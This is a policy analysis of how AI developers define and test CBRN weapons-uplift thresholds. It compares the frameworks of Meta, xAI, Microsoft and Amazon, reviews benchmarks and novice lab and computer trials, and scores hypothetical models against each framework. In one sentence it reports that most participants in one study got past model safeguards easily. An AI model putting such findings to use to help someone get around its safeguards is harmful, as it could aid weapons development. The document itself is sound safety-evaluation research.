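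Nemesys concluded that the model was below the "overall CBRN threshold". But it found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons, where the model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics. This response is the best evidence that Amazon's practice is stricter than its framework, which does not require new safeguards for a model below the threshold.

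The model helped most with radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of the five automated tests in the table is devoted to them. An evaluator who relied on those tests would probably have missed this, which is also a good argument for studies with people.

However, the threshold does not include the word "overall". It refers to "a CBRN weapon", so a model that lets a novice reliably make and use a radiological weapon crosses the threshold no matter how little it helps with the other three kinds. The verdict may mean that participants made better radiological plans with the model's help but would still have failed too often, in which case the model was below the threshold. Or Nemesys may have combined the results for the four kinds of weapon so that three low results offset a high one, which the framework gives no basis for doing.

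Krishna and colleagues do not settle which reading is right. They place the model below the risk threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but leave radiological weapons out of that list. They conclude that the model does not enable "material uplift for weaponization", which is hard to reconcile with a meaningful uplift in planning unless "material" means more than "meaningful", and Amazon defines neither word.

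If the radiological result had met the threshold, senior leaders would have had to review the safeguards, and Amazon would have had to retest the model with the new filters before releasing it. The evaluation includes no results for the model with those filters.

The study probably tested novices, because 800 weapons experts would be hard to recruit and the threshold is about non-experts. But Krishna and colleagues do not report how many participants worked without the model, what the control group could use, how long people had, or how large the radiological effect was. They also don't describe the participants' education, so readers can't tell whether a typical participant resembled the school leaver or the chemist, and that could easily change the result.

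As with Nova Premier, the safeguards may have affected the results. Krishna and colleagues take the low chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirmation that Amazon's "existing safety systems" are effective, which suggests that participants used the model with at least some of its protections on. If so, the study can't show whether the model lacks the necessary knowledge or has it and refuses to share it. The model has crossed the framework's threshold only in the second case, and Amazon may then release it only after establishing that the safeguards are adequate.

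### From a plan to a weapon

The evidence for Nova Premier consisted of answers to separate questions, and the only effect Amazon describes for Nova 2.0 Lite was on planning. Neither evaluation observed anyone producing or deploying a weapon, and for obvious reasons no evaluation will. Answering questions and planning both belong to the early part of the pathway, before anyone has to obtain materials or work with them.

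Such evidence can still give Amazon reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold. If novices keep producing plans with fatal errors even with the model's help, they are unlikely to succeed reliably in practice. The inference is weaker if the participants had only a few hours, since an attacker could spend months using the model to correct the plan.

Showing that a model is above the threshold is much harder. Even with a sound plan, a novice might contaminate a culture or get caught buying supplies. An evaluator who insisted on proof of reliable production would never find it, so a strict reader of Amazon's sentence could keep clearing models almost regardless of how good their plans became. OpenAI and Meta avoid this by treating a model as over the threshold when they cannot rule it out. Amazon's framework has no such rule. Amazon says it will act when evaluations "demonstrate"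 that a model has the capability, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is dangerous.

In Amazon's defense, it uses more than one kind of evidence. Amazon acknowledges in its framework that a single evaluation will usually not be enough, and it calls for a combination of benchmarks, expert testing and uplift studies. It had outsiders carry out the most important CBRN work, and it has published more about its own models' CBRN tests than Microsoft has. Nova's modest virology scores also make the verdicts plausible, even if the studies behind them have weaknesses.

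### An old framework and a new open model

Amazon promised to revisit its framework at least once a year and to update it "as necessary". The February 2025 version was still current when Amazon reported to the OECD in November 2025 and when it published the Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation in January 2026. Amazon does not appear to have released a newer one by early December 2026. It may have reviewed the framework and found nothing to change, which would satisfy the promise. Meta, xAI and Microsoft have all revised their frameworks in the meantime.

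Amazon's models have changed more. *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), which AWS published when it launched the series in December 2025, described Nova 2 Lite as a model for everyday work and Nova 2 Pro as the company's most intelligent. Customers could use Pro in preview at the time. The January evaluation covered only Lite, because Amazon publishes these reports once a model is generally available, and no evaluation of Pro appears to have followed. Customers can therefore use a stronger model before outsiders see any test of it against the threshold.

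*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Amazon was retiring most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier, to concentrate on one new frontier model. On December 1, Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software engineering and agents, and published its weights. In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding test DeepSWE, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 21.3% on Terminal-Bench Science, far behind Astra's 67.9% but ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, a previous-generation model.

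The lack of a lower tier matters more for models with open weights. Amazon dealt with Nova 2.0 Lite's radiological uplift by adding filters and monitoring on its own servers, but it can't do the same for people who run Ergo on their own hardware. The framework calls for security measures that keep unauthorized people away from the weights of a model over the threshold, which would seem to rule out publishing them. But the threshold doesn't prevent Amazon from publishing the weights of a model just below it, one that considerably improves a novice's plans without making success reliable.

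## Can the tests show whether a novice is helped?

The most common tests can show that a model knows too little to help a novice, but they can't show that a novice using the model would complete a laboratory procedure. Most tests ask the model experts' questions with no novice involved, whereas a novice threshold concerns a person using a model. Leading models now outscore experts on most of these tests. Yet in the largest laboratory trial published so far, novices who used AI models completed a demanding series of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

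### From a test score to a novice

A high score on the Virology Capabilities Test shows that a model can solve problems that virologists find hard. To conclude that the model would help a novice make a weapon, a developer must also assume that the novice would ask the right questions, notice wrong answers, have the manual skill to follow the right ones, keep going through weeks of work, and obtain the materials and somewhere to use them.

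An expert who writes a test question describes the experiment in technical terms and includes the observations that matter, so part of the diagnosis is already in the question. A novice might leave out the detail that explains a failure. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested models without this help. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, which xAI and Amazon used.) An AI agent received a real laboratory's records up to some decision and had to choose the next step without being told which records mattered. Across 20 tasks, the best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, Grok 4.7 met 30% and Muse Spark 1.3 met 28%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice, unlike an expert, usually can't supply such hints.

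Wrong answers also do more damage in a long procedure than on a test. A model that scores 90% on a test has only about a 35% chance of giving correct advice on every step of a ten-step procedure, if it is right equally often on each step. People can repeat a failed step, but only if they realize which one failed.

Test scores can also understate the help a model gives. Most tests allow one attempt per question, while a real user can ask follow-up questions for weeks and compare the answers of several models.

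### Epoch AI's review of developers' tests

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published biological tests of eight developers for the research group Epoch AI. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common public tests were the Virology Capabilities Test, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP. By June 2025, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart, but the Virology Capabilities Test was not.

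Ho and Berg also considered the virology test the most informative of the three, because its questions require practical know-how. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, uses altered versions of published protocols, but an attacker could download the correct versions. Many WMDP questions reminded Ho and Berg of a science quiz.

Developers' private tests were harder to judge because the companies published little about them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that score. That would be 125%, and the company did not explain whether such a score was possible. Ho and Berg found Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's tests of Llama 4 less comprehensive than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no biological tests from xAI, which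 published its first results that August. Their review did not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mostly because the tests measured too little. In particular, they left out manual skill and access to a laboratory. Virologists describe such access as "difficult to acquire without being noticed". But many people already have it, and the tests did make the danger plausible, so Ho and Berg thought that Anthropic had been largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

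### Is practical know-how a real barrier?

Skeptics of the danger often point to the barrier of tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this barrier is weak and that safety assessments relying on it create a false sense of security. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. From this case and past efforts to document work with viruses, they listed the requirements of such projects that a model can put into words.

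They then questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their account, all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

The conversations are better evidence than a multiple-choice score, because they show that a model can explain a whole procedure. But the researchers asked the questions themselves and could recognize a good answer, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. The Norwegian case shows that one determined amateur succeeded at chemistry, but not how many others failed or whether virology is equally accessible.

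In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it, running a protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which even high-school students can learn quickly. But most students have teachers, so their success doesn't show how far a novice would get alone.

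In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory study with eight people and basic protocols. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the study found no sign that its model Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. This suggests that novices can manage simple tasks without AI. The study was too small, and its tasks too easy, to show much about harder ones.

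### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but not language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. The trial included no models from Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon.

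The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed from an inventory. Together, the tasks modeled the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a low-risk virus. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each person belonged to. The table shows the success rates, which come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

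| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which five people achieved without AI models and four with them. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This is compatible with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them.

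The partial results favor the models more. Participants who had models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The models of mid-2025 most likely helped novices a little, and a very large effect is improbable.

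About four in five participants were undergraduates, and a similar share came from STEM fields, so they resembled the people with basic technical backgrounds in Anthropic's policy and the "medium-skilled" actor in Microsoft's. The trial provides less evidence about Microsoft's "low-skilled" actor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends leaving people with no technical training out of such evaluations, except in the nuclear domain, because they couldn't act on a model's advice. It also excludes people with medium or high skill because their existing ability would inflate the measured uplift. The second reason is weak, because a control group of equally skilled people would show how much such people can do without the model.

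The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to buy materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. An attacker could take longer and might be more motivated.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Of the 77 people with AI models in the cloning task, 60 got as far as requesting materials and 56 of these seemed to have chosen the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. These results at first suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, later showed that many people had requested both right and wrong materials and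 then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% from the earlier count. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials. But choosing the materials was a purely computational step, where a model should have been most useful, and the models often gave incorrect advice.

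This weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier, as Brent and McKelvey would expect, but it also counts against their claim that older models could already guide a motivated user. A model that gives accurate instructions to a researcher may still mislead a novice who describes the problem badly.

The distinction affects how long the trial's result will remain valid, because a better model can give a novice better advice but can't make their hands steadier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and handled poorly written prompts better. They think a trial with newer models could find a larger effect.

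### Why are the results better on a computer?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from the same period, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, for up to 13 hours on the hardest. People with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, and people who could also use AI models got over 17%. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two percentages.

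On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 28% with AI models and 5% without them. Experts with internet access scored 22%. Novices with models also outscored the experts on two of the three other tests for which the study had expert scores.

The study's design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without STEM backgrounds took the written tests, including the one in virology, and alternated between working with and without models. The study randomly assigned conditions only to the other 47 people, who could program and did the coding and agent tasks. Some participants also had experience in evaluating or prompting AI models, which a typical novice lacks.

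One reason for the larger effect is that a novice at a computer can hand in the model's answer. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, scoring 49% against 25% on a test of molecular biology. In a laboratory, someone still has to do the procedure. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what a sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like. Two-fifths of the people with AI models never uploaded an image to them.

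The studies also counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each question or task, whereas Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks. Much of the benefit models give on computer-based tasks may come from finding information. In the one set of tasks where models did not help, participants had received the key paper at the start. They scored 53% with models and 58% without, though a missing instruction and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable.

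Safeguards gave little protection in the computer study. About 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past the safeguards.

### Questions in a beginner's language

Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, looked at what models tell people who write like novices. He wrote 73 harmless science questions in simple language and put them to ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. He tested Meta's Muse Spark on only 21. To measure practical usefulness, he counted the numerical details in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes.

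Gemini and Muse Spark gave very detailed answers. ChatGPT gave no numbers in more than half of its written answers, and Claude's answers were short and included a few refusals. A second set of questions included 11 that hinted at harmful intent, and Muse Spark and Gemini both missed several of these hints.

The study included no novices, so it doesn't measure uplift. Counting the numbers in an answer rewards length and repetition, and a wrong temperature counts as much as a right one. Still, beginners' questions are closer to how a novice would use a model than expert-written test questions are. The large differences between products also suggest that the help a novice gets depends on how a company has set up its model to answer, as well as on the model's knowledge.

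### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

Google explained the usual logic of these tests in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). The information in Google's multiple-choice questions is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm. A model that can't answer them is therefore unlikely to help an attacker much, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. The blog post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* calls this a "weird one-directionality".

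Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is dangerous, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10% of new models would give novices serious help, and all of these pass the test. If 30% of the harmless models also pass, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27), or about 27%. If 90% of the harmless models pass, the chance falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.81), or about 11%, barely above the 10% chance before the test. A failed test would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails.

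A harder test can distinguish between models again, but a model's failure on it may be less reassuring. A novice might need only competent help with a standard procedure, which a model could provide even if it failed at research-level problems. Failing a test rules out danger only if any dangerous model would pass it. The testers must also get the model to do its best, which Amazon may not have done when Nova Premier refused or deflected a third of the prompts.

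OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary laboratory work. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. This should help show whether a model can deal with the messy results that a beginner gets, but the test still doesn't involve a person being helped.

Trials with people can provide direct evidence, but they are slow. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to a co-author's post published by METR (2026). SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks as much cheaper and easier to repeat. The difference in cost is smaller than that suggests. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities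 Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but within months models often score too high for it to remain useful.

Many developers therefore add safeguards when they can't rule out a capability. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on the refusal test that Meta uses, reports that Anthropic applied equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8. Google took precautionary measures for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro even though it had placed both below its critical level for CBRN weapons.

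Adding filters before a trial proves the danger makes sense if an unnecessary filter, which inconveniences some researchers, does much less harm than a missing one, which could contribute to a catastrophe. Filters also take months to develop, so a company that waits for proof may have none ready. But when no test can rule out danger, every strong model ends up in the same category, and the threshold no longer shows which models are more dangerous.

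The METR post proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks run in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the company could then tighten the safeguards on a released model, but only if the model runs on the company's own servers. If a company plans to publish the weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, the trial would have to come first.

### What the evidence means for each kind of threshold

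The same evidence can settle one kind of threshold and leave another open.

| Evidence | Threshold: significant help to a novice | Threshold: a novice can complete the whole pathway | Threshold: a score on a named test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score on a test that a dangerous model would have to pass | Probably not crossed | Very probably not crossed | Not crossed, if this is the named test |
| High score on the same test | Can't be ruled out | Can't be ruled out, but far from shown | Crossed, if the score is above the limit |
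| Novices do better on computer tasks | Crossed, if such help counts as significant | Not shown | No bearing |
| Novices complete laboratory work much more often | Strong evidence that it is crossed | Some evidence, but materials and release remain untested | No bearing |

The 2026 studies do not settle whether models give novices "significant" help. Models from mid-2025 helped novices a great deal on a computer and perhaps a little in a laboratory, and a company that has not defined "significant" could cite either result. The results justify safeguards at a company that acts unless it can rule out the danger, but perhaps not at a company like Amazon, which acts only when tests demonstrate the danger.

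The answer is clearer for an end-to-end threshold. Only about 5% of the novices with AI models completed Active Site's core tasks, although they had a laboratory and materials. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 2.62 times the control group's rate, only about 17% would have completed them, which is too low to count as reliable. These results are for 2025 models, and a developer can't assume that they still hold for those of late 2026.

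A score threshold makes it clear whether a model has crossed it, but the company still has to justify the number. When Active Site's trial began, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial still found no significant effect on completing the core tasks. A limit well below expert level, like the 15% in xAI's draft, would therefore have triggered safeguards long before anyone could detect that effect in a laboratory. That could be a sensible safety margin, but a company can't tell how large the margin is without repeating such trials with models that have different scores.

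## Would the same model cross all four thresholds?

The same model would probably not cross all four thresholds. If a model helped novices with several steps towards a weapon but did not enable them to complete one, Meta would have to add safeguards before releasing it, Microsoft probably would too, and Amazon would not. Nobody outside xAI could say what xAI would do. The table compares the lowest weapons tier in the current frameworks of Meta (April 2026), xAI (June 2026), Microsoft (February 2026) and Amazon (February 2025).

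| Part of the tier | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | Low and moderate skill actors; separately, high-skilled actors | "Malicious actors" | People with, for example, a STEM education; separately, experts with PhD-level education | A "non-subject matter expert" |
| Weapon | Chemical or biological; known and medium-impact for the less skilled | Any CBRN | Any CBRN; known for STEM-educated people, novel for experts | Any CBRN |
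| How much help | Model could be "a material factor" | Not published | "Meaningful uplift" | "Material uplift" from expert-level, interactive instruction |
| Baseline | No general-purpose AI when choosing outcomes; existing AI models in uplift studies | None stated | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Public research and tools, such as internet search |
| Pathway | Contribution to any one threat scenario | None stated | Developing and delivering the weapon | Reliably producing and deploying the weapon |
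| Duty | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Develop and deploy only if the risk is acceptable | Reduce the risk to low or medium before release; pause if that is impossible | No deployment until appropriate safeguards are in place |

### Four invented models

Four sets of hypothetical test results show what these differences mean in practice. In each test, a developer switches off the model's safeguards and asks people to carry out a harmless imitation of making and using a weapon. A control group has internet access but no AI.

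- High scores only: the model outscores experts on written tests, but novices who use it do no better in the laboratory than the control group.
- Partial progress: novices do much better at several steps, but none of them finishes.
- Matched by a rival: most novices finish, but a free model from another company helps them just as much.
- Experts only: trained virologists who often failed to produce a known, high-impact agent now usually succeed, while novices gain nothing.

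The next table gives the most likely verdict under each framework. It includes the older frameworks of Meta (February 2025) and xAI (August 2025) because both companies have since changed their thresholds considerably. "Release" means the company could release the model without adding safeguards against weapons.

| Framework | High scores only | Partial progress | Matched by a rival | Experts only |
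|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Probably release | Do not release | Probably release | Do not release |
| Meta, 2026 | Probably safeguards first | Safeguards first | Safeguards first | Safeguards first |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Release | Probably safeguards first | Microsoft's choice | Release |
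| Amazon, 2025 | Release | Release | Amazon's choice | Release |

xAI's August 2025 verdicts are all the same because its criterion was a refusal rate. They assume that the system, with its existing safeguards on, answers 3% of restricted queries, which is below the limit of 1 in 20. At 10%, xAI could not have deployed any of the four models, including the one that helps no novice in the laboratory. Evidence about people had no effect on the result. xAI used its judgement earlier, when it decided which queries to restrict.

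Readers cannot tell from the June 2026 version of xAI's framework which of the four models would be acceptable. xAI estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with risk tiers, but it has not published the tiers. It also says the decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

### High scores, but no help in the laboratory

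The model would not cross Amazon's threshold, which requires it to enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. Novices who do no better with the model are nowhere near that. Microsoft would also find no "meaningful uplift" for a person with a STEM education, so it would rate the model medium at most, which permits release. Both companies would still have to decide how far to trust the trial, since even the largest real one, by Active Site, could easily have missed a substantial effect.

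The answer probably differs between Meta's two frameworks. In 2025, expert-level scores would have led Meta to test the model further, but a high rating required the model to significantly enhance performance on important capabilities or tasks. Meta could reasonably have relied on the laboratory result and released the model.

In its 2026 framework, Meta asks whether a model "could" contribute substantially to a scenario. Where possible, it compares test results with a level that it believes would remove an attacker's bottleneck, such as expert performance. A model that outscores experts is therefore likely to count as high risk unless Meta gives the laboratory trial more weight than the tests. The framework does not specify which should take priority. Meta's practice so far suggests caution, since its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* assessed the model as "likely" high risk before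 safeguards, without an uplift study in chemistry or biology.

### Partial progress

Amazon's threshold requires that a novice finish reliably, so the model would not cross it, however large the gains at individual steps. The model is probably high risk under Microsoft's framework, but Microsoft would have to decide whether better performance at some steps amounts to "meaningful uplift" in the ability to develop *and* deliver a weapon.

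Suppose an attack has five steps. The model raises a novice's chance of success from 30% to 60% at three of them and leaves it at 10% at the other two. The chance of completing all five rises eightfold, from about 0.03% to 0.2%, but in a trial with a hundred people in each group, probably nobody would finish. Microsoft's wording would allow it to describe this result as either a large uplift or no uplift in practice.

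Meta's 2025 framework is clearer here because its high level covered significant improvements on "key capabilities or tasks", so partial progress was enough. The model also rates high under the 2026 framework, because it is a material factor. In both versions, Meta may also consider whether an attacker could get restricted materials or a laboratory, and could use this to argue that progress at the other steps would make little difference.

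In August 2025, xAI tried to prevent this sort of partial help by restricting five "critical steps": planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding how to alter a pathogen's traits, and experimental methods. But if the novices had improved at something outside these topics, such as general laboratory technique, xAI's refusal criterion would not have counted the answers that helped them.

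### A free rival gives the same help

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would probably have released a model that let most novices finish, as long as a free rival did the same. The model would not have counted as critical, because Meta reserved that level for scenarios that "would not occur without this particular model", a requirement the Center for AI Policy had criticized. Read literally, the high level did not cover it either, because Meta defined a high-risk model as one that gives significant uplift but does *not* enable a scenario. An uplift study would not have changed this, because under Meta's definition the control group could use existing AI models, including the rival.

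Meta would now rate the same model high or critical, because a model can be a material factor even if another would have done just as well, and Meta now chooses its outcomes based on what people can do without general-purpose AI. One route to the critical level still requires that the model "uniquely enable" a scenario, but Meta has deleted the sentence about "this particular model" from its definition, so it has to judge what "uniquely" means when two models help equally. It would also have to disregard its definition of an uplift study, which has not changed.

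By the skill levels in Microsoft's appendix, the model is at least high risk. Microsoft may also compare it with open-weight models, a step that has been optional since February 2026. If the rival's weights are public, the model adds no uplift by that comparison, so Microsoft's result depends on whether it chooses to count the rival. Amazon's result depends on whether its baseline includes other companies' models, which Amazon does not specify.

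xAI had a similar exception in August 2025. xAI could let Grok answer a dangerous request if the information was "already readily and easily available", and it might have regarded a free chatbot's answers as available in this sense. The exception is gone from the June 2026 version, but market analysis is among the information that xAI may collect about a risk, so a rival could still influence the decision.

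There is a reasonable argument for taking rival models into account. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, withholding another inconveniences legitimate users and does little to stop an attacker. The argument is weaker if the rival model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer may add filters or withdraw it.

### Only experts benefit

If a model helps only trained virologists, whether it crosses a threshold depends on which users the threshold covers. Amazon's threshold concerns non-experts, so the model does not cross it. Microsoft may also release the model, because its high level doesn't cover experts unless the weapon is novel.

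Meta would rate it high under both versions, because CB 2 covers high-impact weapons in the hands of high-skilled actors. That rating is still open to judgement, because Meta's scenarios involve a "well-resourced group", which might not include a virologist working alone. The 2025 version of CB 2 covered only biological weapons, so a model that helped trained chemists make a high-impact chemical weapon would not have met it until Meta added chemical weapons in 2026.

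xAI's refusal criterion applied to everyone except vetted users, so a virologist's training made no difference. Its current framework gives no skill level for CBRN weapons. The conclusions about trained people in the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 model cards suggest that the company does consider experts, but not how much help to them it would accept.

### Which differences matter most?

Changing one part of Amazon's threshold at a time shows how much each part matters. If Amazon replaced its "non-subject matter expert" with Microsoft's person with a STEM education, all four verdicts would stay the same. If it required only "meaningful uplift" instead of reliable production and deployment, the model that helps people make partial progress would probably cross the threshold. If it compared people with a control group that had no AI, the model whose rival is equally helpful would cross too. The model that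 helps only experts would be covered only if Amazon's threshold included experts.

The distinction between novices and experts matters a great deal, but exactly how a novice is described matters less in these examples than how much of the pathway a model must cover and what it is compared with. This is partly because the examples treat novices as a single group. If a model helped chemistry graduates but not school leavers, Microsoft could rate it high risk, while Amazon's verdict might depend on whom it had recruited for its study.

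The consequence of crossing a threshold can matter as much as the threshold itself. Meta's 2025 and 2026 frameworks treat partial progress and experts the same way. But under the 2025 framework, the rating kept a model inside the company until Meta had reduced the risk, while under the 2026 framework it mainly determines which safeguards Meta prepares for the release.

### How precise do outside reviewers find the thresholds?

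Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They drew the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The "risk analysis and evaluation" scores are the most relevant here because they cover how a company defines its thresholds. The "best practices combined" row shows what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the framework that scored best on it. The last column gives the safety framework grades from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published in July.

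| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% | D |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% | Not graded |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 17% | 20% | – |
| Highest of any company | 34% | 28% | 49% | B− |
| Best practices combined | 51% | 28% | 75% | – |

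Stelling and colleagues looked for paired indicators, one of how dangerous a model is and one of how well its safeguards work. If the first reaches a set level, the second must reach its own set level, and the company should explain why that keeps the risk below the maximum it will accept. Amazon has a danger threshold but no figure for its safeguards. In August 2025, xAI had only a figure for its safeguards. Meta's 2026 framework comes closest to having both, since a high rating triggers a refusal test with example pass marks, but Meta does not explain why a system that passes would pose an acceptable risk.

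The study's scores are a poor guide to which threshold is strictest. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had written down a practice, and acknowledge that a company could do well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, scored 27%, one point below the best, although it would probably have let Meta release a model that guides novices through a whole attack if a free rival model did the same. Microsoft's framework scored half as much, yet it would probably require safeguards for partial progress and Amazon's would not. The scores also predate Meta's and xAI's 2026 revisions, and other researchers might have scored vague passages differently.

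Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, so they could consider Meta's current framework but not xAI's. The Future of Life Institute recommends that Meta make its thresholds measurable. It criticizes xAI more harshly, saying that no procedure connects a breach of a threshold to a deployment decision, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". That was true of xAI's capability tests, which had no limits attached, but less true of the 1-in-20 criterion, which was still a condition of deployment in the version then in force.

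### The case for leaving room for judgement

The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knows how to write a threshold that is both precise and good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that estimates of future risk are too uncertain to support a reliable numerical limit on harm. Microsoft gives a similar reason for preferring qualitative thresholds.

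The invented models support this view to some extent. A fixed limit on test scores would restrict the model that gives novices no help in the laboratory. A rule that applied only once novices finished the task would miss the model that makes every attempt eight times as likely to succeed. An experienced evaluator could do better than either rule by considering both kinds of evidence and the quality of the trial. The scores given by Stelling and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty is general, since a company that copied every competitor's best practice in risk analysis would still reach only 28%.

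A company may also publish less than a full rule because a precise threshold might reveal which steps stop most attackers. Meta withholds the details of its scenarios partly for this reason. Companies can instead share such details with a few outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, but kept a list of worrying CBRN capabilities and shared it with selected organizations, including an AI safety institute.

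These are good reasons to use judgement, but they don't justify leaving it solely to the company selling the model. Other industries do have established practices for this, such as internal audit and a senior risk officer with no stake in the launch. The best practices combined would score 75% for risk governance, while the four companies scored between 15% and 24%. Meta has since named the two executives who decide, which makes it clearer who is responsible but does not make them independent.

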